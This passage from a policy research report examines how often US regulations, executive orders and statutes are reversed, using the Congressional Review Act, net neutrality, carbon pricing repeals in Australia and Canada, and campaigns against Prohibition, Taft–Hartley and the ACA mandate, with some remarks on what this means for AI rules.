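| 42, by December 2025 | More than 109,000 rules issued by March 2025 | About 0.04% |
| 20, by the end of 2024 | The same 109,000 rules | About 0.02% |
| 42, by December 2025 | More than 500 disapproval resolutions introduced by March 2025 | About 8% |
| 42, by December 2025 | 59 resolutions that passed both chambers by December 2025 | 71% |

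The dates in the top and third rows do not match. Ballotpedia's totals for rules and resolutions stop in March 2025, but Trump signed at least nine of that year's 22 resolutions in June or later, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). Counting only through the end of 2024 roughly halves the share of all rules overturned. The same Ballotpedia page gives both 37 and 42 as the total number of resolutions as of December 2025, because Trump signed five on December 11 and Ballotpedia updated only some of the figures.

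The 8% also understates the share of targeted rules that were overturned, because members of Congress often introduce the same resolution in both chambers. If every targeted rule had two resolutions, the share would be about 17%. The percentage of resolutions that become law also varies greatly from year to year. Members introduced 67 resolutions in 2017, the most in any year from 1996 to 2022, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. Fifteen of them, or 22%, became law that year.

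Congress has cancelled few major rules by disapproval vote, even when they were issued late in a president's term. The Biden administration issued more than 100 major rules during the period open to review by the next Congress, excluding those with court-ordered deadlines, according to the Regulatory Review essay. Congress cancelled two of them, partly because officials had finished their most important rules earlier in 2024 and had considered the risk of disapproval before approving later ones. Revesz has an interest in crediting his old office for this, but the timing alone would have protected the earlier rules.

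Some advocacy groups lost rules because they had pushed for quick results. Five of the rules that Congress cancelled by disapproval votes in 2025 had been issued late in Biden's term under court-ordered deadlines, which groups had won by suing the agencies. The agencies now face limits on issuing similar rules. The groups might have done better to wait for a friendlier Congress.

The 60-day window also protects rules less than it used to. Only 13 of the 22 disapprovals in 2025 followed the traditional procedure. Three cancelled waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emissions standards, although the Senate parliamentarian and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, had both concluded that the waivers were not rules under the act. Six cancelled federal land plans, the oldest from 2022, which the agency had never submitted to Congress because it did not consider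 them rules. The auditor decided that they were, which started a new window. A future Congress could use the same method against old agency guidance on AI that was never submitted.

According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026), Democrats are preparing to take control of Congress after the 2026 midterms. They could pass resolutions against the Trump administration's rules, but Trump could veto them, as Biden did 11 times. A large group of rules will probably next be at serious risk in early 2029, if the presidency changes party and the new president's party controls both chambers.

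### How long executive orders last

A president can revoke an earlier president's executive order without a vote in Congress or a public comment period. Thrower (2017), in *The Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity*, examined the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She found that an order's survival depends on its fixed characteristics and on the later political climate.

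Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended Thrower's data to nearly 6,500 orders signed by January 2021. Leaving out ceremonial orders, such as those closing offices for a holiday, they found that presidents had never revoked 74% of the rest. They also found that survival models of the kind Thrower used gave different results depending on their setup. Their main analysis therefore uses a simpler measure, which is whether a president revoked the order during the next presidential term.

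The next president undid 11% of executive orders, or roughly 3% a year over a four-year term. The probability was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued while one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. These effects are large compared with 11%, but most orders still survived a change of party.

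Much of that survival is probably due to a lack of interest, since many orders deal with routine administration and a new president gains little from revoking them. Presidents of the same party as the signer made most of the revocations in the data, and 29% of revocations were by the president who had signed the order. This looks more like routine upkeep than organized opposition. The 74% also includes orders signed shortly before the data ended, which no successor had time to revoke.

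Contested orders can be reversed far more often than the 11% average suggests. President Reagan barred US aid to foreign organizations that provide abortions, and new presidents reversed the policy at all five changes of party in the White House from 1993 to 2021, though the policy is famous precisely because presidents keep reversing it. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders, including the one on AI. The study's data end too early to include those revocations.

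Presidents also change orders without revoking them. *Between Two Fires*, a study of unilateral policy change, reports that presidents later altered 50% of the orders signed between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group. Fewer than 1% of the amendments essentially rewrote an order, so most amendments probably would not count as reversals.

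How long an order lasts also depends on what it does. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoked 21% of orders that directly release, move or assign government property or staff, and 30% of orders that set rules for future conduct. A successor can cancel a plan for more border wall, but the miles already built remain. An order requiring AI developers to send test results to the government every year would be easy to revoke, while an order that published existing results would be nearly impossible to undo.

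### Courts and the repeal of agency rules

A new administration that wants to undo an agency rule usually has to issue another rule. The Supreme Court established this in 1983, when it rejected the Reagan administration's attempt to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. *President Trump's Deregulation Initiatives Are Exercises in Futility*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that an agency must follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to issue one, and that the repeal must pass the same court test. The agency must ask for public comments, answer the important ones and give good reasons for the change, which is hard if its own earlier analysis found that the rule's benefits far exceeded its costs.

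The first Trump administration often failed that test. *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) tracked 278 legal challenges to agency actions that ended between 2017 and January 2021, in a ruling or because the agency backed down. Agencies won 23% of them, compared with about 70% in studies of earlier administrations. They won 13 of the 79 cases about deregulation (16%) and 6% of the cases about delaying a rule.

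Hostile judges explain only part of this record. Agencies won 45% of the time before Republican-appointed judges, much better than their 16% before Democratic appointees but still low by historical standards. Inexperience does not seem to explain the losses, since agencies were still losing at a similar rate at the end of the term. Many lost because they had skipped required steps or exceeded the powers Congress had granted. A more careful administration could avoid some of these mistakes, so the 16% win rate is a poor forecast for all future repeals.

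These rates also leave out every rollback that nobody challenged. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts* (Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto) instead starts with all 1,870 major rules from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration, whether they added or removed duties. Opponents challenged 397, or 21%. Courts ruled on 320 of those and fully upheld 49%. They therefore ruled at least partly against about 163 rules, or roughly 9% of all major rules.

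The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates industries that can afford to sue, has a much worse record. Opponents challenged 76% of its major rules, and 36% of the challenged rules survived in full. If every challenge had ended in a ruling, about half of the agency's major rules would have lost at least in part. Some of those losses were minor. If mixed results are counted more generously, including cases where a court left a rule in force while the agency fixed it, the agency's success rate rises to about 62% and the share of its major rules that lost falls to about 29%. For an AI safety rule with well-funded opponents, the EPA's record is probably a better guide than the 9% for all major rules.

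There is less evidence for the period since 2025. The White House budget office counted 646 deregulatory actions in 2025, but Government Executive reported that the administration's totals include guidance documents and rules that were no longer in effect. A review in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (March 2026) found that the administration had erased only a handful of major rules. The biggest repeals have also been slow to reach a final ruling. The EPA has repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, a finding that supports federal climate rules, but E&E News' *Trump gutted climate rules in 2025* (2025) warned that rulings on the main climate repeals might not come in 2026.

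The administration may do better in court this time. Trump's appointees now hold 28% of federal judgeships, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump 2.0 Environmental Case Scorecard*, and many favor a limited role for regulators. Agencies have also changed their arguments, and in several cases now claim that Congress never gave them the power to issue the rule they want to repeal. Just Security's *Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook* calls this a gamble because courts may reject the argument, but a win would also stop later administrations from bringing the rule back.

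### Net neutrality

US net neutrality rules have gone through nearly every kind of reversal an agency rule can face. They require internet providers to treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing particular sites or charging for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose majority usually belongs to the president's party, adopted strong rules by a 3–2 vote in February 2015. To do so, it classified broadband as a telecommunications service, like the telephone network, which gave it much more power over providers. Providers sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rules in 2016.

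After Trump took office, a new FCC majority voted 3–2 in December 2017 to repeal the net neutrality rules, which ended in June 2018. Supporters of the rules tried to cancel the repeal under the Congressional Review Act. They won 52–47 in the Senate, but the House never voted. They also sued, and in 2019 the same appeals court upheld most of the repeal but struck down the part that barred states from making their own rules. California began enforcing its own net neutrality law in 2021.

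The FCC restored the federal rules in April 2024, again by a 3–2 vote. That was too early for the next Congress to review them, but a different appeals court, in Cincinnati, suspended the rules before they took effect. In January 2025, the court ruled that the FCC had no authority to classify broadband as a telecommunications service.

The FCC lost because the Supreme Court had changed how judges read statutes. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so the Washington court could uphold both the 2015 rules and their repeal. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, and the Cincinnati judges decided for themselves what the law meant. Their ruling is harder to undo than the 2017 repeal because a new FCC majority cannot vote the rules back. Supporters now need a new statute or a different court decision.

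The federal rules were in force for about three of the ten years after June 2015. A forecaster who stopped collecting data in May 2024 would have recorded them as repealed and later restored, although the restored version never took effect. Dimenstein and colleagues found that almost three-quarters of the FCC's major rules that were challenged in court survived in full. California's law was still in force when a court struck down the federal rules.

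### Statutes, agency rules and executive orders

Of the routes in this section, only a court ruling can undo a federal statute, since the United States has no national referendum and a disapproval resolution can cancel only an agency's action. State statutes also face a risk from petitions in the 23 states that allow them, mostly in the first months, because opponents usually have only about 90 days to collect signatures. A sponsor who expects a well-funded petition could budget for a ballot campaign or ask for an exemption such as Colorado's safety clause.

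A statute can still lose much of its effect if it leaves the important decisions to an agency. In 2022, Congress created a charge on methane leaks from oil and gas sites. In 2025, a new Congress cancelled the EPA rule implementing the charge, though the charge remained law. If a frontier AI law directly required developers to publish safety plans, developers would still have to publish them if Congress cancelled a rule about the plans' format. But if the law let an agency decide which developers had to publish plans, a disapproval vote could leave no developers covered.

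When an agency finishes a rule strongly affects whether a new Congress can hold a disapproval vote on it. The review period for the Congress of 2025 began on August 16, 2024, so it covered rules finished that autumn but not those finished that spring. Early rules still have to survive lawsuits and a new administration's attempts to repeal them. Clear authority in the statute helps with both, and a detailed record of costs and benefits makes a later repeal harder to defend in court.

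A funder should expect little benefit from an executive order on a contested subject after the presidency next changes party. Suppose an order has two years left before an election that the president's party has a 50% chance of losing, and a president from the other party would certainly revoke it. The funder could expect two years of benefits before the election and, on average, two of the four years after it, for a total of four. The order would be worth more if officials used the first two years to do something a successor could not undo.

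## What happened to carbon prices in Australia and elsewhere?

Australia's parliament repealed the country's carbon price in July 2014, two years after it took effect. The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* lists 100 carbon prices that have been in force at some time, and governments have abolished 13 of them, including 11 in Canada. Carbon prices that faced an organized repeal campaign have survived much less often, and five of the eight best-known targets of such campaigns are gone.

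A carbon price makes emitters pay for the greenhouse gases they release. A government can set the price through a carbon tax, or let the market set it through an emissions trading system, in which companies buy and sell permits. Many governments have adopted a carbon price, so we can compare what happened across them instead of relying on a single famous repeal.

### The Australian repeal

Before the 2010 election, Labor's prime minister, Julia Gillard, told voters there would be no carbon tax under a government she led. The election left Labor without a majority, and Gillard agreed to a carbon price with the Greens and independents whose votes she needed. Parliament passed the Clean Energy Act in November 2011.

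From July 1, 2012, about 350 of Australia's largest emitters needed a permit for each metric ton they released. The government sold permits at a fixed price of A$23, which rose slightly in the second year. The market was due to set the price from July 2015, according to They Vote For You's *Clean Energy Legislation (Carbon Tax Repeal) Bill 2013* (2014), and Labor planned to bring that date forward by a year. The law had created an emissions trading system with a temporary fixed price, but nearly everyone called it a carbon tax. Households paid indirectly through higher electricity bills, and the government used part of the revenue to compensate them with income tax cuts and higher pensions.

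Tony Abbott, who led the conservative opposition, promised to "axe the tax" and made a "blood oath" to repeal the carbon price. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes a campaign in which politicians attacked the price in parliament, right-wing commentators attacked it in the media, industry groups lobbied against it, and opponents held heated rallies. Protesters marched in Sydney on the day the price began. Large companies also wanted it repealed. When it was, the mining company BHP Billiton complained of its "detrimental impact on Australia's competitiveness", according to *Australia abolishes divisive carbon tax* (2014).

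Abbott's coalition easily won the House of Representatives in September 2013, but Labor and the Greens could still block bills in the Senate, and they rejected the repeal in March 2014. New senators took their seats that July, including three from a party founded by Clive Palmer, a mining businessman. *Australian carbon tax repeal fails after surprise vote* (Donald, 2014) reported that Palmer had agreed to support repeal if the government kept key renewable energy laws. His senators nevertheless helped vote the bills down a second time because of a dispute over amendments.

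The government introduced a new bill on July 14 and accepted amendments that Palmer's party had rewritten three times. The Senate passed it on July 17 by 39 votes to 32, according to InDaily's *Carbon tax abolished by Parliament* (2014). Only Labor and the Greens voted against it. Repeal had been one of the government's main promises at the election ten months earlier, but it still depended on a handful of senators from minor parties.

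### Emissions before and after

The best-known estimate of the carbon price's effect covers electricity, which produced most of the emissions subject to the price. Marianne O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo of the Australian National University found in 2014 that emissions from the main electricity market were 8.2% lower in the two years of the price than in the two years before. They estimated that the price had prevented 11 to 17 million metric tons of emissions, only part of the fall. Electricity use had also been falling for other reasons.

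Emissions from the same market rose again in the year after the repeal. The increase overstates the repeal's effect, because some of the earlier reduction could not have continued. Tasmania's hydroelectric stations had drawn down their reservoirs to sell more power while the carbon price made coal expensive, and they had to generate less afterward.

Labor had forecast that the law would cut emissions by 160 million tons by 2020, according to the National Law Review's *Australia repeals carbon tax* (2014). That figure covers more than electricity, so it is not directly comparable with the estimate for the first two years, but it suggests that the repeal came before most of the intended benefit.

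### What outlasted the Australian price

Several parts of Labor's climate program survived. The Abbott government tried to abolish a public bank that invests in clean energy, an agency that funds renewable technology, and the Climate Change Authority, which advises on targets. All three still exist. Parliament kept the requirement that electricity retailers buy renewable power, though it cut the 2020 target by about a fifth in 2015. Most of the tax cuts that had compensated households for the carbon price stayed.

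On the day of the repeal, Labor's new leader, Bill Shorten, promised to take another emissions trading system to the next election (Owens, 2014, *Carbon tax repealed by Senate at the third attempt*). Labor lost that election and the one after it. After it returned to power in 2022, it chose instead to tighten a policy that Abbott's government had created.

That policy, the Safeguard Mechanism, sets emissions limits for large industrial sites. When it began in 2016, the limits were so loose that they had little effect. Since July 2023, most limits have fallen by 4.9% a year, and a site that exceeds its limit must buy credits to cover the difference. The World Bank counts the policy as a carbon price only from 2023.

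Nine years after repealing its national carbon price, Australia adopted a narrower one through the Safeguard Mechanism. It covers 26% of the country's emissions, compared with roughly 60% under the 2011 law, and a company pays only for emissions above its limit.

### Canada's household charges

Ontario's emissions trading system lasted 18 months. It began in January 2017 and covered industry and the fuel households buy. Doug Ford's Progressive Conservatives promised to scrap it, won the provincial election in June 2018 and ended trading within weeks. In Alberta, a new conservative government repealed a carbon tax on fuel in 2019, a little over two years after it started.

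Carbon pricing soon returned to both provinces, because a 2018 federal law allowed the national government to charge for fuel in any province without an adequate carbon price of its own. The federal charge reached Ontario in April 2019 and Alberta in January 2020. A higher level of government can therefore restore a policy that a lower level has repealed, as well as override one that the lower level has kept.

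Opposition later focused more on the federal charge. Pierre Poilievre, the federal Conservative leader, campaigned for years on the slogan that Abbott had used. In March 2025, with an election approaching, the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, used regulations to cut the rates to zero from April 1. Until then, the charge had applied to 21 fuels and combustible waste in ten provinces and territories, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025). After winning the election, the Liberals proposed removing the charge from the statute, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price from Canadian law* (2025).

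Poilievre's party lost the election but still got the repeal it wanted, because the party that had introduced the charge repealed it. A forecast based only on which party would win the election would have missed the repeal.

British Columbia also ended its carbon tax on April 1, 2025, almost 17 years after the tax began in 2008. The tax had survived the 2009 election, which the province's main opposition party lost after promising to repeal it. Global carbon tax revenue fell by 20% in 2025, largely because of Canada's federal repeal, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

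### Canada's industrial price

Canada kept its carbon price for heavy industry but has weakened it. The industrial systems charge a company only for emissions above a benchmark, which is set per unit of output. A company that emits less than its benchmark earns credits, which it can sell to one that emits more. Provinces can run their own systems if those systems meet a federal standard.

Alberta's government froze its industrial price at C$95 a ton in May 2025, citing US tariffs. A year later, it agreed a new schedule with the federal government, which EY's *Alberta revises industrial carbon prices* (2026) compares with the old one:

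| Year | Earlier schedule | Schedule agreed in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | C$110 | C$95 |
| 2030 | C$170 | C$115 |
| 2040 | No further rise scheduled after 2030 | C$140 |

The 2030 price is about a third lower than planned, and even the 2040 price is below the old schedule's price for 2030. The Pembina Institute, an environmental research group, estimated in *Weakened industrial carbon price harms Canada's economic future, abandons international commitments* that the delay would add 230 million tons of emissions over 15 years.

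The official price was already a poor guide to what companies paid. In May 2026, credits in Alberta traded at about C$40, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026), because there were too many of them. The new agreement sets a minimum price for credits, starting at C$60 in 2030, so it could raise the actual cost of emitting even though it lowers the official price. Traders seem to doubt that it will. Credit prices fell further in August, and companies hold about 60 million tons of unused credits, nearly four times what emitters owed for 2025, according to Foundation Economics' *2025 Alberta TIER Compliance Results* (2026).

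Repealing one part of a law can weaken another part that nobody has amended. The end of the household fuel charge also shrank Alberta's industrial system. Many small oil and gas sites had joined the system while the federal charge was in force, and Foundation Economics found that many of them left after it ended.

Saskatchewan went further and paused its industrial price in April 2025. The World Bank now lists that price as abolished. The other provinces' industrial systems remain in force, and in October 2026 a working group of federal, provincial and territorial officials began to discuss linking Canada's carbon markets, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Federal, provincial, and territorial governments launch working group to boost cooperation* (2026). Overall, Canada's industrial price counts as weakened, not reversed.

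### Ballot campaigns in California and Washington

California passed its main climate law in 2006. In 2010, before the state had started its emissions trading system, opponents put Proposition 23 on the ballot with money from the oil refiners Valero and Tesoro. The measure would have suspended the law until unemployment had been 5.5% or less for four consecutive quarters. Unemployment was then above 12%, and California had rarely met that condition in previous decades, so the suspension could have lasted many years.

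Voters rejected the proposition by about 62% to 38%. The trading system started in 2012, and the legislature has since extended it twice, most recently to 2045. It now covers 76% of the state's emissions, including those from gasoline.

Washington State's carbon trading system began in January 2023 and faced a repeal vote less than two years later, in November 2024. Brian Heywood, a hedge fund manager, was largely responsible for getting the measure, Initiative 2117, on the ballot. It would have repealed the law and barred the state from adopting another such system. Its supporters blamed the law for high gasoline prices. About 62% of voters chose to keep the law.

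In both states, voters rejected repeal by wide margins in a separate vote on the law. In Australia and Ontario, repeal was one promise among many in a general election, and the winners treated their victory as a mandate for it. Two votes are too few to show that a separate vote makes repeal less likely, particularly since voters in these states favor climate policy more than most Americans do.

### States that left the northeastern US market

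The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative is an emissions market for power plants in the northeastern United States. It began in 2009 with ten states. Two operating members have left and later returned, and a third state adopted the rules but never took part:

- New Jersey's Republican governor, Chris Christie, withdrew the state at the end of 2011. A Democratic successor, Phil Murphy, brought it back in January 2020, after eight years outside.
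- Virginia joined in 2021 under a law passed by a Democratic legislature. Republican governor Glenn Youngkin took the state out at the end of 2023, and a state court ruled the next year that he had needed the legislature's approval. Virginia returned on July 1, 2026, as Graham (2026), in *Virginia formally back in Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*, reported, under a new Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger.
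- Pennsylvania issued a regulation to join in 2022, but courts blocked it before power plants had to pay. The state abandoned it in a budget deal in November 2025.

New Hampshire's legislature also voted to leave, in 2011, but the governor vetoed the bill. The other founding states have stayed in throughout.

Membership has changed mainly when the governorship changed party. Governors withdrew New Jersey and Virginia without a new statute, and both states rejoined when the other party returned to power. The market had kept running, so neither state had to build a new one. Virginia now plans to return some of the revenue to electricity customers, according to Hafner (2026) in *Virginia is back in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*. That may make it harder to win support for another exit.

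Members have left twice in about 175 state-years of participation, or 1.1% a year. This excludes Pennsylvania, which never began taking part.

### An abolition rate for carbon prices

The World Bank's 2026 list contains 87 carbon prices in force and 13 that governments have abolished. Based on the list's start dates, the 87 have been in force for a combined 880 years or so. The 13 abolished prices add roughly 65 years, using approximate end dates. Thirteen abolitions in about 950 years is a rate of 1.4% a year, at which 13% of carbon prices would be abolished within a decade.

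Five of the 13 abolitions were replacements. Alberta replaced its industrial system twice, and each old version counts as an abolition. Three Atlantic provinces ended their own carbon taxes in 2023, when the federal charge took over. Excluding these five leaves eight abolitions and a hazard of about 0.8% a year.

A carbon price on the list counts here as a target of organized opposition if a leading party made ending it a central election promise, or if opponents put its repeal or suspension on the ballot. Eight well-known cases qualify. Australia, Ontario, Alberta, British Columbia and the Canadian government each abolished one. California's and Washington's survived, as did Canada's federal industrial price, which Poilievre had also promised to repeal.

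| Group | Ever in force | Abolished | Share | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All listed prices | 100 | 13 | 13% | 1.4% |
| Canada | 19 | 11 | 58% | About 9% |
| All other countries | 81 | 2 | 2% | About 0.2% |
| Known targets of a repeal campaign | 8 | 5 | 63% | About 9% |

The 63% is probably too high for all contested prices, because the eight cases come from well-known fights and not from a search of every party's promises. Germany's price on heating and road fuel, for example, is still in force although the far-right Alternative for Germany has promised to scrap it. If a full search found ten more targets and all had survived, the share would fall to 28%, still about twice the share for all prices.

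The 13% has the opposite problem, because it includes many prices that hardly anyone has reason to fight. Of the 87 prices in force, 32 are below US$10 a ton. Poland has had one since 1990, and its listed price rounds to zero. Lilliestam et al. (2025), in *Sequencing, spending, and symbolism*, warn that having a carbon tax is not in itself a sign of progress on climate policy. Also, 38 of the 87 prices, including 14 of the 32 lowest, began in 2020 or later, so opponents have had little time to reverse them.

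The list also misses some reversals. It treats the northeastern US market as a single price, so the departures of New Jersey and Virginia don't appear. It shows Slovenia's tax as continuous since 1996, but I4CE's *In the absence of a carbon tax in Canada* reports that Slovenia reinstated the tax in 2023 after a gap. The list also has no category for restored prices. Australia's partial return, Slovenia's reinstatement and the return of two states to the northeastern market make four restorations, and a count of the 13 would miss three of them.

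Canada's 11 abolitions were not all independent either. British Columbia and the Northwest Territories ended their carbon taxes on the same day the federal charge ended, because they no longer had to meet a federal requirement.

### Do prices that households notice fall first?

A common explanation for these outcomes is that voters rebel against a price they see at the gas pump but ignore one that a factory pays. Canada fits it well:

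| Canadian prices | Ever in force | Abolished | Still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices that cover household fuel | 9 | 8 | 1 (Quebec) |
| Prices for industry only | 10 | 3, including two that Alberta replaced | 7 |

The Canadian provinces of British Columbia, Alberta and Ontario each ended a carbon price on household fuel and now have one for industry. Australia also went from a carbon price that raised electricity bills to one that applies to large industrial sites. In France, a planned increase in the carbon tax on fuel set off the Yellow Vest protests in 2018. The government cancelled the increase, and the rate is still about €45 a ton.

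UCLA researchers found a similar pattern in ordinary gasoline taxes. Increases seldom lasted in the 155 countries they studied, and the exceptions typically followed extreme crises, such as civil wars or economic collapses.

Outside Canada, though, many carbon prices on household fuel have lasted for decades. Eleven national carbon taxes that cover transport fuel and began by 2014 are still in force, including Slovenia's, which was interrupted. Sweden's and Norway's taxes both date from 1991 and are now US$155 and US$170 a ton, far higher than Canada's federal charge ever was. Quebec, California and Washington also price carbon from gasoline, and Washington's voters kept their law after a campaign largely about gasoline prices.

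Carbon prices that only companies pay are not always safe from reversal, as Saskatchewan's pause showed. The northeastern US market charges power plants, but New Jersey and Virginia both left it. Youngkin called Virginia's participation a hidden tax on electricity customers, much as Abbott had presented a charge on about 350 emitters as a tax on everyone. Who legally pays may therefore matter less than whether opponents can show voters a cost on their own bills.

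The explanation also accounts better for why carbon prices are abolished than for why they are weakened. Alberta's industrial price never provoked a mass campaign like the one against the fuel charge. Oil producers and other large emitters objected to its cost, and the province and the federal government negotiated a lower price. Industry could get much of the relief it wanted without persuading voters to repeal the system.

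## How did the largest US repeal campaigns end, from Prohibition to the health insurance mandate?

Three US domestic measures have provoked the biggest repeal campaigns since 1900, and opponents fully repealed only one of them, national Prohibition, in 1933. A clause of the Taft–Hartley labor law has survived for 79 years. The Affordable Care Act survived a repeal attempt in 2017 but has lost many of its provisions, including the penalty for going uninsured. Changes that Congress passed in 2025 could reduce coverage more than ending that penalty did.

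### Three campaigns that stand out

Mayhew and Yan took their counts of newspaper articles from a book by Ragusa and Birkhead, which groups the articles into six-month blocks from 1877 to 2017. Five peaks since 1900 are more than twice as high as any other. Two of them, in 1930 and 1932–33, came from the fight over Prohibition. Mayhew and Yan set aside the 1939 peak because it concerned the Neutrality Act, which was foreign policy. The last two came from the failed attempts to repeal Taft–Hartley in 1949 and the Affordable Care Act in 2017.

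They also checked that a major party had called for repeal in its national platform. Democrats called for repeal of Prohibition in one platform, in 1932, and of all or part of Taft–Hartley in nine platforms between 1948 and 1980. Republicans called for repeal of the health care law in their 2012 and 2016 platforms.

### Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution banned the production, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks. Congress approved it in 1917, when war had made grain scarce and turned opinion against the mostly German American brewers. The states ratified it in 13 months, and the ban took effect in January 1920. Few US policies have had stronger legal protection, because opponents needed two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states to repeal it.

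The federal government relied on the states to help enforce Prohibition, but that help soon faded. Nearly every state passed its own enforcement law, but many provided little or no money. In 1926, state legislatures budgeted eight times as much to enforce fish and game laws as to enforce Prohibition. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923, and Nevada, Montana and Wisconsin followed later in the decade. In many large cities, politicians campaigned against the ban and juries would not convict.

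During the Great Depression, opponents of Prohibition began to argue that a legal liquor industry would create jobs and pay taxes. After the Democrats' landslide in 1932, Congress proposed a repeal amendment in February 1933, and the states ratified it before the end of the year, faster than they had ratified the ban. Six states kept their own dry laws, and Mississippi's lasted until 1966.

National Prohibition was in force for just under 14 years, but in places such as New York and Chicago it had lost much of its effect long before its repeal in 1933.

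### The right-to-work clause

In 1935, the Wagner Act established workers' right to organize unions. A wave of strikes in 1945 and 1946 helped Republicans win Congress, and in 1947 they passed the Taft–Hartley Act over President Truman's veto. It restricted several union practices, and its section 14(b) guaranteed that states could pass "right-to-work" laws, which ban contracts requiring workers to join a union.

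Democrats regained Congress in the 1948 election and claimed a mandate to repeal Taft–Hartley, but they failed the next year despite large majorities. Most members of both chambers, including many Democrats, especially from the South, had voted for the act in 1947 and did not change their minds. Unions then concentrated on repealing section 14(b) and lost again in 1965.

The clause has become more important since then. The number of states with right-to-work laws rose from 19 in 1965 to 26 in 2023. Mayhew and Yan cite research suggesting that these laws reduce the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 percentage points, an effect they call remarkably large. If the estimate is right, the clause has weakened the party most likely to repeal it.

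Taft–Hartley was also the result of a successful campaign by employers and their allies, who had opposed the Wagner Act from the start and after 12 years got Congress to narrow it. The Wagner Act's core is still in force, so it counts as weakened rather than repealed. A search for repeal drives finds only the unions' later campaign to reverse Taft–Hartley.

### What the insurance mandate did

President Obama signed the Affordable Care Act in March 2010. It offered states federal money to expand Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and subsidized private insurance sold through new online marketplaces. It also stopped insurers from refusing sick customers or charging them more. Healthy people could then wait until they fell ill to buy insurance, which would leave insurers with expensive customers and push up premiums.

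Congress included the individual mandate to discourage people from waiting to buy insurance. Most Americans had to have coverage or pay a tax penalty. By 2018, the penalty was the larger of $695 or 2.5% of annual income, capped at the price of the cheapest basic marketplace plan, according to American University's *Repeal of ACA Mandate Linked to Rise in Uninsurance Levels*.

The mandate was a political liability from the beginning. Obama had attacked the idea while seeking the Democratic nomination in 2008, after his campaign's polling suggested it would lose votes. After the law passed, voters in Missouri, Oklahoma and Arizona approved state measures against mandates, and officials in 26 states sued. The Supreme Court upheld the mandate in 2012 as a use of Congress's power to tax.

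The same ruling weakened the law's Medicaid expansion. Congress had expected every state to take part, because a state that refused would lose all its federal Medicaid money. The court ruled this threat unconstitutional, which made expansion optional. Twenty-two states had not expanded Medicaid by 2015, but only ten still had not in early 2024.

### Why full repeal failed

After Republicans took control of the House in 2011, much of the legislative activity against the Affordable Care Act took place there, according to Redhead and Kinzer's *Legislative Actions to Repeal, Defund, or Delay the Affordable Care Act* (2016). Between 2011 and 2015, the House passed four bills to repeal the entire law. The Senate passed none of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Actions to Modify the Affordable Care Act in the 111th-115th Congresses* (2018).

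Budget reconciliation lets a simple Senate majority pass certain changes to taxes and spending without facing a filibuster. Republicans in Congress used it to pass a bill undoing large parts of the Affordable Care Act, and Obama vetoed it in January 2016. Republicans could vote for the bill safely because they knew it would not take effect.

That changed in 2017, when Donald Trump became president and Republicans controlled both chambers. In May, the House voted 217 to 213 for a bill to replace much of the law. Republicans held 52 Senate seats, so they could lose only two of their own members if every Democrat voted no. In July, the Senate voted 57 to 43 against a broad replacement and 55 to 45 against a plan to repeal major parts of the law after a delay. Republican leaders then offered a much smaller bill, nicknamed "skinny repeal", which would have ended the mandate's penalty and suspended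 a similar one for employers. It failed 49 to 51 when three Republicans, Susan Collins, John McCain and Lisa Murkowski, voted against it.

By then, millions of people had insurance through the law, and many states with Republican governors were receiving its Medicaid money. Mayhew and Yan think the failure supports a long-standing finding in research on welfare states that governments rarely succeed in directly rolling back social benefits on a large scale.

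Election results also suggest that voters punished lawmakers both for passing the law and for trying to repeal it. In the 2010 midterm, House Democrats who had opposed the law did significantly better than those who had supported it, after researchers controlled for other factors. In 2018, the 20 House Republicans who had voted against repeal did better than those who had voted for it.

### How the penalty went to zero

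Five months after rejecting skinny repeal, the Senate approved its best-known provision as part of a tax bill. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 22, 2017, reduced the penalty for not having health insurance to zero starting in 2019. Collins and Murkowski voted for the final bill.

The mandate was easier to attack alone than as part of the whole law. It was among the law's least popular provisions, as the Commonwealth Fund (2018) noted, and ending the penalty also saved the government money. The Congressional Budget Office's *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate* (November 2017) estimated that repeal would reduce deficits by $338 billion over ten years, mostly because fewer people would use subsidized insurance or Medicaid. Republicans could use the savings to offset part of the cost of their tax cuts.

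Congress passed the tax bill through reconciliation, which suited a change to a tax penalty. The bill left the requirement to have health insurance in the law but removed the penalty for ignoring it. The Congressional Budget Office had expected this to have nearly the same effect as repealing the requirement, because few people would buy insurance only to comply with the law if there was no penalty.

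### The predicted and measured loss of coverage

In November 2017, the Congressional Budget Office predicted that ending the mandate would leave 4 million more people uninsured in 2019 and 13 million more in 2027. It also expected premiums for people who buy their own insurance to be about 10% higher in most years. The office warned that it was revising its methods and that the new ones would probably produce smaller estimates. In 2018, it cut the 2027 figure to 8.5 million, according to HealthExec's *Individual mandate repeal won’t be as bad for insurance coverage*. Modeling for the Commonwealth Fund that year estimated that between 2.8 million and 13 million fewer people would be insured, depending on how people respond to penalties.

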